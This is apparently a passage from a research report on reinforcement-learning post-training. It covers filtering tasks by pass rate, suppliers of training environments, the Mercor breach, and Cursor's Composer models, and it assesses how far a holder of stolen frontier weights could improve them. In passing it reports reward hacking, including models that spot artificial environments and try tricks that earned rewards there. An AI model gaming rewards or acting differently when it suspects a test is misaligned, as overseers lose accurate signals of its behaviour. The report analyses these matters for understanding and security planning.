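Guessable questions can appear to have the right difficulty. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a pass rate of 25%, so by the formula about 90% of its groups would be useful, although the rewards would reflect only luck. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot's report on an early reasoning model, excludes multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. For other questions, Moonshot has a model guess the answer eight times without reasoning and removes the question if any guess is right. Ring-1T's developers kept their multiple-choice science questions but rewrote them as open questions.

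Developers also have to remove or rewrite tasks that they can't check reliably. Moonshot excluded proofs, and Step 3.5 Flash's developers dropped questions without a single final answer. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that rewrites questions instead. If an answer has the form (a + √b)/c, a language model changes the question to ask for a + b + c, so the checker only has to compare whole numbers.

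The developer can then measure pass rates. Moonshot generated ten answers to each question with a fine-tuned version of its model. Senghaas and colleagues saved computation by using 4-billion-parameter models to label problems for their 106-billion-parameter model. They ran eight or 16 attempts per problem.

Difficulty labels from another model may not fit the one in training. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and the open gpt-oss-120b, on 15,470 mathematics problems, grouping the problems by whether a model solved them in all, some or none of eight attempts. The two models' results fell into different groups for 32.3% of the problems. Raising the token limit from 16,000 to 64,000 reduced the share that gpt-oss-120b never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%. A useful measurement of difficulty therefore needs the same model and token limit as the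 training run.

Eight attempts also give only a rough estimate of a task's pass rate. A model with a 95% chance of solving a task on each attempt will succeed on all eight about two-thirds of the time, so a filter may discard the task as fully solved. When Lu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b eight new attempts at about 1,250 problems it had already failed eight times, it solved 9.5% of them at least once.

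There is no standard range of acceptable pass rates. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 25% to 75% as an example, while *What Broke & Why* suggests roughly 20% to 80%. Lu and colleagues keep any problem with mixed results, as long as at least one correct answer finishes within the token limit. A narrow range wastes fewer rollouts but leaves fewer tasks, which matters when suitable tasks are scarce.

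Finally, the developer sets how often to draw from each subject. Senghaas and colleagues had 29,300 science problems but only 2,200 web-research questions. Drawing at random from their five main collections would have made science about 40% of training and web research 3%. Step 3.5 Flash's developers avoid this imbalance by drawing from each subject with a fixed probability.

### Filtering during training

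Pass rates measured before training soon go out of date. *DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling, which discards any group in which every rollout passed or every rollout failed. The inference engine keeps generating rollouts from new prompts until it has a full batch of useful groups.

*DAPO* reports that a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 42% to 50% when dynamic sampling was added. The system already included several other changes, so dynamic sampling might have a different effect on its own.

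Generating the discarded groups still takes GPU time. *DAPO* argues that this needn't slow training much, because a synchronous system spends most of its generation time waiting for the longest rollouts. An asynchronous system has less idle capacity, so the extra rollouts would probably slow it more.

Dynamic sampling can waste a lot of generation when the pool of problems is unsuitable. Lu and colleagues combined about 78,000 public mathematics problems and found that gpt-oss-120b had mixed results on only 12.2% of them. Dynamic sampling from that pool would generate about eight groups for every one it kept.

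Moonshot instead adjusts how often it samples each task. *Kimi k1.5* describes starting with easier tasks, then sampling each in proportion to 1 minus its success rate. A task the model solves half the time gets ten times the weight of one it solves 95% of the time. But the rule gives the most weight to tasks the model never solves, which produce no useful groups. Starting with easier tasks only reduces this problem.

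Senghaas and colleagues use both approaches. They sort problems into easy, normal and hard pools by recent results and control how many they draw from each. They also discard groups in which all the rollouts pass or all of them fail.

More recent methods try to predict pass rates before generating anything. One of these, GPS, uses a small model that learns from earlier results and applies what it learns across prompts. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that GPS performed about as well as dynamic sampling with 31% to 34% of the rollouts. A predictor that relies on past results has little to work with at the start of a run, so *ThinkPrior* (2026) uses difficulty information from outside the run.

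Another option, described in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), is to start with a few rollouts per prompt and add more where the rewards vary. With this method, a 3-billion-parameter model reached the same mathematics accuracy with up to 2.3 times fewer rollouts. The saving on programming tasks was smaller, at 1.49 times.

In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) try to predict which tasks will become useful later. They briefly train a copy of the model on 512 problems, then compare its pass rates with the original model's across the whole pool. The main run favours tasks that the original nearly always fails but the copy solves more often. The table shows their results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, averaged over three runs.

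| Method | Accuracy | Useful share of generated groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of prompts | 37.7% | 45.8% |
| Dynamic sampling | 38.5% | 47.1% |
| Skipping prompts predicted to be uninformative | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Short trial run | 39.5% | 60.7% |
| Short trial run and dynamic sampling | 40.1% | 62.8% |

The trial run and measurements added 14.7% to the number of rollouts. The main run then matched the best accuracy from random selection after 68.5% of its training, so the net saving was about 17%. That saving is worthwhile, but hardly decisive for someone with enough GPUs to train a frontier model.

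### What filtering can leave out

Training on problems filtered from a public pool helped gpt-oss-120b far more than training on the whole pool. Lu and colleagues measured the model's average score on eight mathematics tests, with a limit of 16,000 tokens. Training on the full pool raised the score by 1.1 points, the filtered problems raised it by 5.8, and new problems based on ones the model had found difficult raised it by 8.6.

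All the training used the 16,000-token limit. The results changed when Lu and colleagues evaluated the same models separately and allowed longer answers.

| Training problems | Score at 16,000 tokens | At 24,000 | At 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 72.5 | 75.9 |
| Filtered public problems | 67.1 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| New problems | 69.6 | 73.5 | 77.4 |

When longer answers were allowed, the model trained on filtered problems did worse than the original. Much of its earlier gain may have come from learning to finish within 16,000 tokens. It still beat the original at every limit on a separate set of 47 harder problems, so the training had not simply made it worse at reasoning. Doubling the original model's token limit added more points than any of the training did.

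The choice of tasks also affects how the model improves. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) describes a range of training goals, from solving a task at least once in several attempts to solving it every time. It shows that changing the training prompts can shift the goal even if the reward stays the same. Dropping tasks with a 95% pass rate saves computation, but a coding agent that fails one routine job in 20 still needs to become more reliable.

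Tasks that the model never solves at first may become useful later. *PRISM* (2026) tracked programming problems that an 8-billion-parameter model initially never solved. Its pass rate on them rose steadily during training on a broader mix of tasks. A developer should therefore set such tasks aside and retest them rather than delete them.

Medium difficulty may not be best when there are very few tasks. *Beyond Variance* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on just two problems and found that pairing an easy problem with a hard one worked more reliably than choosing problems on which the model's results varied. With a modified training algorithm, the pair gave results competitive with training on 1,209 problems. The model was small and specialised, so the finding may not apply to a frontier model trained on thousands of tasks.

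Filtering can also select faulty tasks. Suppose the model would always solve a task, but sandbox crashes cause 2% of rollouts to fail. About 15% of the task's groups will then look useful, even though the model learns nothing from those failures. Upstage excludes rollouts that fail because of the environment. If more than half the group remains, it duplicates valid rollouts to restore the original group size. Otherwise, it discards the group.

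### How a pool wears out

Tasks become less useful for training as the model gets better at them. Ellison and colleagues give the example of a task whose pass rate rises from 55% to 92%. By the formula, its chance of producing a useful group falls from 99% to 49%. *DAPO* reports that the share of prompts its model always solved kept increasing during training.

When training Composer 2, Cursor drew harder tasks more often in later stages, using the number of turns and thinking tokens in each rollout as a rough guide to difficulty. Both are easy to measure, but a long task may be tedious rather than difficult. For Composer 2.5, Cursor both selected and created harder tasks during the run.

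Cursor also never trained Composer 2 on the same prompt twice, which uses up a pool of prompts quickly. At Ring-1T's rate of 480 prompts per step, the roughly 73,000 tasks that Senghaas and colleagues used would last about 152 steps. Reusing tasks would make the pool last longer, but the model would solve more of them with each pass.

Some methods get a training signal from tasks the model already solves. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts new rollouts partway through an earlier failed attempt, which makes failure more likely. The paper reports consistent gains over the starting model. This could keep a pool of tasks useful for longer, but it mainly trains the model to recover from mistakes on familiar problems.

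A program that generates tasks can keep raising their difficulty. *Frontier Learning* (2026) adjusts the difficulty of puzzle, mathematics and graph problems as the model improves. On one task it scored 71.8, compared with 33.3 for a baseline that had stopped improving. This works well when a program can both generate a problem and calculate its answer, which is much harder for realistic software or office work.

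### Public tasks and a stolen frontier model

Gpt-oss-120b solved 81.5% of the 78,000 public math problems in the pool on all eight attempts and never solved 6.3%. Current frontier models are much stronger, so they probably solve a larger share every time. If a stolen model also always solved that 81.5%, at most 14,400 problems would remain, enough for 30 steps at Ring-1T's rate. Some of those would also be too easy, and some may have wrong answers.

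Comparable figures for coding are harder to find. *What Broke & Why* says the public sets HumanEval and MBPP are too easy to train a capable model. It recommends R2E-Gym-Lite, which has 4,578 problems, for a 14-billion-parameter model. Many of those problems would probably also be easy for a frontier model, which may even have memorized some public solutions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that OpenAI stopped reporting one software-engineering test after finding evidence that frontier models could reproduce its accepted fixes from memory.

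The holder could make public problems harder by lowering the token limit, but this might mainly teach the model to write shorter answers. Harder tasks would be more valuable.

Finding out which tasks are hard enough is comparatively simple, because the stolen model can attempt them and the verifier can count the passes. Running the model eight times on each of the 78,000 mathematics problems would take 624,000 rollouts, the same number as 162 training steps of Ring-1T. Doing the same for 100,000 agentic environments would take 800,000 rollouts, some of which could last hours. The holder of the weights could avoid much of that work by measuring pass rates during training, when the useful rollouts also improve the model.

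Creating harder tasks is more difficult when no stronger model is available to help. Lu and colleagues used five strong models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to write and solve problems for gpt-oss-120b. Even so, in a sample of 150 new mathematics problems, three other frontier models unanimously rejected 8% of the answers. A stolen frontier model might create tasks by combining problems it can already solve into longer ones, or by removing features from well-tested programs. Tasks that neither a program nor the model can check would still require experts.

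## Companies that supply environments and expert labour

AI developers often hire experts through specialised suppliers, which recruit lawyers, accountants or programmers, turn their knowledge into tasks and scoring criteria, and check the results. The market is now large enough that someone with stolen weights could buy much of what the theft left out, but not what suppliers make exclusively for one customer.

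### What developers buy

The simplest product is a preference label, which records the answer a person liked best out of several. Suppliers also sell demonstrations of tasks done well, and problems with worked solutions. In the Sequoia Capital talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the supplier Mercor, describes a shift around 2024 from labels by low-skilled crowds to work by professionals, who mostly write tasks and rubrics.

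A finished office environment combines those tasks with the documents of a realistic project and working copies of programs such as Salesforce. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test from one of Mercor's main rivals, has 50 tax environments containing 1,789 files. In one example, a client who left her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly found that either date would qualify her for a tax break, but it didn't warn her that she would lose it if the sale was delayed past August 2027. The person writing the rubric has to know tax work to include that warning.

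Developers are also paying for management. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 unnamed people at suppliers and AI developers for the research group Epoch AI. One founder said the large suppliers' main advantage is that they can staff a project faster than a developer could hire.

### One order, from specification to delivery

Foody's talk explains how Mercor builds a legal environment:

1. The developer chooses a kind of task and agrees a price, such as $2,000 per task.
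2. Lawyers from large firms write a scenario based on a real project and outline its emails, messages and files. AI models help fill in the details.
3. Mercor loads the documents into copies of office programs.
4. The lawyers write the tasks and rubrics. One task compares the maximum liability of an oil-tanker company with that of an energy company.
5. The model that the developer wants to improve attempts each task ten times. Software and human reviewers check that the rubric ranks the attempts as an expert would.

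The developer then decides whether to accept the work. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the most important criterion is resistance to reward hacking, which takes many rounds to achieve. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. If every rollout fails, the task may be impossible, so another expert has to solve it without seeing the answer.

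### The main suppliers in late 2026

Mercor has published the most about its size. In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, and claimed a network of more than five million experts. Mercor also bought Deeptune, which had spent two years copying hundreds of business programs.

茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays a report by the news site The Information on a Mercor financial document. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, with 91% coming from companies that develop AI models. By June, its annualized monthly revenue had reached $2 billion. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, cautions that the headline figure is gross revenue, about two-thirds of which Mercor passes on to contractors.

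Figures for Surge AI are less certain. SiliconANGLE (2025) relayed a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that annual revenue exceeded $1 billion. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, estimates about $1 billion a year. It also reports that Scale AI's revenue exceeded $1.4 billion in 2024, before Scale lost much of its business with other developers.

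Two other established suppliers have moved into environments. Turing builds copies of websites, and Handshake recruits experts through its academic network.

Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 newer environment companies, most of which have fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Mechanize builds a small number of high-quality coding environments. Dataconomy reports that Mechanize works with Anthropic and offers engineers up to $500,000 a year. Bespoke Labs simulates whole companies, including their code, support tickets and email, and has raised $40 million (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato pays professionals to recreate their own jobs as simulations. It has raised $19 million in total (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

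### Prices and spending

| Purchase | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task, usual range | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain, unnamed interviewees |
| One task, full range at Mercor | $50 to $10,000 | Foody, in the Sequoia Capital talk |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of a complex program such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain, one unnamed interviewee |
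| Contract with one supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter | Barber and Denain, unnamed interviewees |

At the usual prices, 100,000 tasks would cost between $20 million and $200 million. Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computation for each task in training, which would add $240 million. A cheap but faulty task can therefore waste more money on computation than it saves on the purchase price.

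Foody said some frontier developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At $2,000 each, that would cost $100 million, about equal to Mercor's average monthly revenue from all customers in the first half of 2026. Orders of that size must be rare, or most of the tasks must be much cheaper.

Mercor's experts probably earned less on average than the $150 an hour Foody used as an example. Foody reported 2.5 million hours of expert work in the second quarter. Even if Mercor had earned June's rate throughout the quarter, its revenue would have been $500 million. If two-thirds of that went to experts, their average pay was at most about $133 an hour.

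Estimates of what developers spend differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates Anthropic's spending with coding and computer-use suppliers at tens of millions of dollars a year. Wing VC has invested in Bespoke Labs, so it has both contacts and a financial interest in the market. Both estimates could be right, because the higher figure was a plan and the lower one covers only some suppliers.

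Mercor's accounts are firmer evidence for the market as a whole. Model developers paid this one company about $560 million in six months. That is still small compared with computing costs. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

### What makes these relationships hard to copy

A developer and its supplier have to agree on many details that neither publishes, such as how much credit a mostly correct legal memo deserves. Kourabi and Patel report that expert contracts typically last at least a quarter and that Anthropic sometimes advises new suppliers on building environments. They also believe Anthropic requires most suppliers to use particular sandbox software. A new customer would have to work out its own standards.

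Quality control is another obstacle. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. For example, reviewers have to notice when contractors let a chatbot do the job.

Developers also pay to keep their best material from competitors. Two founders independently estimated that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. Mercor gives important customers separate teams and lets them own the resulting data. Developers reveal little even to their suppliers, because a request for one kind of task could show where a model is weak.

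But only part of the market is exclusive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all buy from Mercor, which has also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on datasets that it sells to several customers. Foody said newer AI developers generally prefer these ready-made datasets.

New suppliers can also grow quickly. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) describes a Paris company that turns corporate emails, chats and project files into environments. Ooak had three people in June 2026 and about 30 by December. It has licensing agreements with about 70 organisations and typically pays $50,000 to $1 million per deal. The revenue figure comes from Ooak and is annualised from only two months of sales, so it is weak evidence of how long the business will last. It does suggest that a small team can begin supplying leading developers within months.

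### Customers leave Scale AI, and hackers reach Mercor

Kourabi and Patel report that after Meta invested in Scale AI in 2025, several developers mostly stopped using Scale because Meta might have learned what data they wanted most. Surge and other suppliers filled much of the gap. Kourabi and Patel also describe major gains from reinforcement learning in the following months, so losing a leading supplier doesn't seem to have held the developers back for long, though they still had their own staff, standards and earlier purchases.

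Mercor's security breach began in March 2026, when a hacking group planted code to steal login details in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have Mercor's data. Lazarus (2026) later described the contents in more detail in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*.

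| Material | Evidence that hackers obtained it |
|---|---|
| Slack data, internal tickets and two videos of contractors with Mercor's AI systems | Samples that Lapsus$ published, which appeared to show this material |
| Up to four terabytes, including source code and database records | Claim by Lapsus$ |
| Contractors' Social Security numbers, passport scans and facial data | Report by Lazarus |
| Records of how Anthropic labels safety data and Meta builds reinforcement learning pipelines | Report by Lazarus |
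| Customers' training datasets | Unconfirmed reports that Nolan mentions |

Meta suspended its work with Mercor after Mercor's data breach, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions. Foody told Lazarus in July that every frontier developer had expanded its business with Mercor since the breach. This appears to conflict with 茄子's report later that month that Meta had not resumed work, unless Foody doesn't count Meta as a frontier developer.

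Someone with stolen weights could use records of labelling standards to help write instructions for new experts, but would still need the experts and the environments. Stolen datasets would be more valuable, because the holder could train the model on them directly until the tasks became too easy. The breach also shows that a developer can protect its own computers well and still lose training methods through a supplier it shares with competitors.

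### What a holder of stolen weights could buy

A holder could order environments without mentioning the stolen model. Such an order would have looked unusual when only a few leading developers trained this way, but Mercor now sells to ordinary companies that train open models. In an example from Foody's talk, training GLM-4.7 on 1,800 tasks with about $500,000 of computation raised its score on corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%. The result comes from the seller, but it helps explain why a bank or software company might place a similar order.

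Very large orders would still attract attention, since few customers need tens of thousands of expert tasks. Custom work also risks exposure, because the supplier tests its rubrics on the customer's model and might recognise a stolen one. The holder could run those tests privately, but would then need its own experts to review the scores.

A holder in China might have more suppliers to choose from. Kourabi and Patel think Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that purchased environments contributed greatly to two of those developers' models, but they give no evidence of particular contracts. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports, citing two unnamed sources, that Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and hopes to sell to Chinese model developers.

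Chinese investors are also backing domestic suppliers. The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* reports that one such company had $30 million in orders in September 2026. That sum would buy between 15,000 and 150,000 tasks at the American prices above. The orders equal only about a twentieth of Mercor's revenue for half a year, but they suggest that a holder wouldn't have to depend entirely on American companies.

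### Replacing experts with models

Suppliers already use models for much of their work. Foody reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, presumably excluding pay for contractors. The disagreement is over whether a model can also decide what counts as good work.

Foody argues that a model can't reliably write rubrics for tasks at the limit of its own ability. Foody says that if a frontier model wrote rubrics for its own mistakes, perhaps half the criteria would be wrong, which is too many for training. Kourabi and Patel are more hopeful about model-written rubrics, though they say developers still mainly use human-made data. Neither side provides measurements comparing model-written rubrics with expert ones, and Foody's company sells expert labour.

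As with other verifier errors, the harm would depend on whether the wrong criteria rewarded bad work or merely added noise.

Foody makes exceptions for some coding tasks and for training a weaker model on tasks written by a stronger one. The second exception could help someone whose stolen model had fallen behind the best publicly available models, but not someone trying to improve on the best model.

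## Companies that continued training on another developer's weights

Cursor built one of the strongest coding models of spring 2026 by continuing to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which anyone could download. It did not pretrain a model or buy environments from any supplier. Cursor and companies like it lawfully do much of what a thief would attempt with stolen weights, so their results are the best available evidence of how far a thief could get. But these companies also had documentation, partners and data that a thief may lack, and at least one of them started from weights that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

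### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how Cursor first compared three open models. Kimi K2.5 scored 83.2% on questions about programming libraries, compared with 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 was better at predicting Cursor's private code and at keeping track of a file through many edits, but K2.5 ran efficiently on Cursor's machines. Cursor ignored scores on agentic coding tests because reinforcement learning can change those skills drastically.

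The next stage was continued pretraining, mostly on code. Cursor spent most of the computation on passages of 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 256,000 and finished with a short round of fine-tuning. To test the value of this stage, it gave three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after pretraining also earned higher rewards. Three copies of one small model are weak evidence, but they suggest that a holder who skipped this stage would gain less from reinforcement learning.

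Cursor updated all the weights during reinforcement learning. It generated rollouts and trained at the same time, swapping in new weights during rollouts. It also used router replay, except that when the trainer's router gave a recorded expert an implausibly low score, the trainer used the expert its router currently selected instead. This partly answers the objection that replay forces training through experts the current model would no longer use.

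Some obstacles were numerical. Cursor ran the trainer's forward calculations in a 4-bit format to match the inference engine, but the standard version of that format made training diverge. The standard version applies one scaling factor to all the tokens in a block of data, so Cursor gave each token its own. Replacing exact division with a faster approximation also ruined training, but only after about a hundred steps, which would have taken between 8 and 25 hours at five to fifteen minutes per step.

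Cursor also had to choose how to measure the model's drift from a reference version, which it penalises during training. If *r* is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the current model's, two common estimates of the drift are

k₁ = −log r

k₃ = (r − 1) − log r

When the models are similar, k₃ varies less than k₁. But if the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives it 0.005, *r* is 100, k₁ is −4.6 and k₃ is 94.4. A few such tokens would dominate the average, so Cursor used k₁.

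### Training inside a copy of the product

During reinforcement learning, Composer 2 ran in the same harness that customers use. Each rollout had its own microVM, which could run a complete development setup with a browser. A private copy of Cursor's servers supplied tools such as code search. The microVMs ran on the platform that already hosted Cursor's cloud agents. That platform can start more than 500 microVMs a second in each cluster.

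In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said that a training environment has to copy the real one closely because the model can sometimes tell when an environment is artificial. It then tries tricks that have earned rewards in such environments. He also said that Cursor didn't need environment suppliers because it could build coding environments from GitHub.

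Part of the reward discourages wasted effort. The penalty for a rollout is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where *x* combines the tokens, tool calls and turns the model used, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, 3 units of effort incur a penalty of 2 and 15 units a penalty of 6. The first three units therefore count for 0.67 each and the next twelve for 0.33 each. An unnecessary step hurts more on a quick job than on a long one.

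When a job exceeds the 200,000 tokens that Composer 2 can read at once, the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the work, so training favours summaries that preserve what matters. According to Cassano, rollouts extended this way can reach millions of tokens.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a way to correct individual mistakes. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, then recovers and finishes the task, the mistake hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's token probabilities. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. Someone with stolen weights could copy this method without a stronger teacher model, because the same model serves as teacher and student.

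### Hosted generation by Fireworks

Cursor ran its own trainer but had Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models, generate the rollouts. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks spent several months working at Cursor to support the run. Cassano said Cursor could have built its own inference engine but preferred to have its engineers work on training.

Cursor trained the model on one cluster and ran generation on several clusters in the United States and Europe. At quiet times, it also borrowed GPUs that normally served Composer 1.5 to customers. After each update, the trainer uploaded only the changes to the weights, as Jiang of Modal proposed. Cursor's run shows that this works for a trillion-parameter model when every weight is being trained. The size of the uploads is less clear. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* puts each one at "a handful of gigabytes", while Dzhulgakov said the changes might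 be 20 times smaller than the full one-terabyte model, or about 50 gigabytes. Either size is small enough to send over ordinary cloud storage.

Cassano also disputes the common belief that generation needs far more GPUs than training. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so a perfectly efficient engine would need only a third as many GPUs as the trainer. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 run, which used an open-source engine, had 44 machines generating and 16 training. By Cassano's reasoning, five or six machines could have handled generation. Any real system would need well over this theoretical minimum, because long rollouts leave GPUs half empty. Still, a holder who relied on open software might need considerably more hardware than Cursor did for the same training.

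### How far the scores rose

| Model | CursorBench 3 | CursorBench 3.1 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, in Cursor's harness | 36.0 | — | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own figures | — | — | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 52.2 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | — | 63.2 | 79.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.4, in Cursor's harness | 63.9 | — | 76.8 | 66.5 |

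The 25-point gain on CursorBench overstates how much better Composer 2 is than K2.5 at programming in general. Cursor built that test from its own engineers' sessions, and Composer 2 had trained in Cursor's harness while K2.5 had not. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixes in several programming languages, Composer 2 beat K2.5 by 8.6 points in Cursor's harness but by only 0.7 points when K2.5 used Moonshot's preferred setup. The gain on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, is more convincing because it was 14.4 points in Cursor's harness and still 10.9 against Moonshot's figure for K2.5.

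Composer 2.5 improved on all three tests, including by 6.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor built it on the same K2.5 checkpoint, so the gains came from more and better training, not a stronger starting model. Outside tests support the result. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored Composer 2.5 at 63 on its index of coding agents, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. A task cost $0.44 with Composer 2.5 and $4.14 with Opus 4.7.

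Cursor had therefore started from a weaker open model and nearly caught up with the leading closed models of the time in one field. Someone with stolen frontier weights would start level with the leaders and have to move ahead of them, and Composer is less direct evidence of whether they could.

### Where the 85% figure comes from

Many accounts repeat Cursor's figure that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute came after the base model. The figure comes from a chart caption on Cursor's product page, which says this share "goes into additional training and RL". It includes both continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Cursor doesn't say how much went to each.

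BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* attributes the remaining 15% of the chart equally to Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, so the total includes Moonshot's work. On these figures, Cursor would have used about 5.7 times as much computation as Moonshot (85 / 15). For Composer 2, the article *Kimi K2.5* reports Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that about a quarter of the computation came from the base model, which makes the ratio about 3. If Moonshot's part was the same in both calculations, Cursor used about 1.9 times as much computation for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. These ratios are rough because Cursor doesn't explain how it estimated Moonshot's part.

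Starting from K2.5 saved Cursor about 15% of the computation that went into Composer 2.5, along with the time and research needed to pretrain such a model. Someone who stole equivalent weights would still have had to supply the other 85% to get the same result. Cassano said Cursor had tens of thousands of GPUs.

### INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect worked on a smaller scale and published far more. Senghaas and colleagues started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a pretrained model from Z.ai, and ran their own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Z.ai had used its own methods on the same base model to produce GLM-4.5-Air, so the two finished models allow an unusually direct comparison of the companies' post-training.

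| Test | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6, programming | 61.5 | 69.3 |
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge and reasoning | 73.9 | 81.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 73.3 | 74.4 |

The whole project, including trial runs, took two months on 512 H200s, or at most about 740,000 GPU-hours. Each reinforcement learning step used 4,096 rollouts of up to 65,536 tokens and took about 25 minutes. Swapping new weights into running rollouts cut the time per step by more than half.

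Prime Intellect's first round of fine-tuning used about 217 billion tokens of public data, much of it reasoning generated by another developer's model, DeepSeek-R1. Imitating that reasoning could account for some of INTELLECT-3's lead over GLM-4.5-Air, but probably not all of it, because INTELLECT-3 also beat the version of DeepSeek-R1 that generated the data, which scored 62.5 on LiveCodeBench. INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when reinforcement learning ended.

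The result shows that a small company with public tasks and public software can outdo the original developer's post-training. However, Z.ai's next model, GLM-4.6, scored 73.0 on LiveCodeBench, ahead of INTELLECT-3. GLM-4.6 is more than three times as large as INTELLECT-3, so its higher score reflects its size as well as Z.ai's progress.

A thief might also not know which optimizer the developer used for pretraining. According to Senghaas and colleagues, post-training works best with the Muon optimizer if the model was pretrained with Muon. A different optimizer can still work, though. Cursor improved K2.5 with Adam, even though Moonshot pretrained its Kimi models with a version of Muon. Cursor switched to Muon for Composer 2.5's continued pretraining.

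### Starting from a heavily trained checkpoint

INTELLECT-3 started from a model that had only been pretrained, whereas a stolen deployed checkpoint would already have had extensive reinforcement learning. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* calls K2.5 a base model but doesn't specify whether Cursor's copy included Moonshot's own reinforcement learning. Even if it did, the large amount of continued pretraining that followed would have changed the model considerably.

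Three runs described earlier are closer to the thief's position because they started from finished models. Applied Compute reported progress with Kimi K3 on a coding task, and Mercor reported a large gain for GLM-4.7 in corporate law. Lu and colleagues added little to gpt-oss-120b's mathematics score once the model could write long answers, and OpenAI had already trained it heavily in that subject. These cases differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but they are consistent with the idea that a finished model can still gain a lot in a field its developer neglected, and much less in one where the developer already trained it heavily.

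Cassano described a similar pattern within a single run. The model improves quickly at first, then enters a phase in which each further gain takes a lot of computation. A stolen frontier model would probably be in the second phase for mathematics and programming from the start.

Cursor also continues to train Composer after deployment. It collects signs that users were pleased or annoyed with the model's work, trains on them, and releases an updated version several times a day. Each request produces only one rollout, so there are no others to compare it with, and Cassano called the method inefficient. The method shows that a deployed checkpoint can keep learning, but Cursor hasn't said how much of Composer's improvement comes from it.

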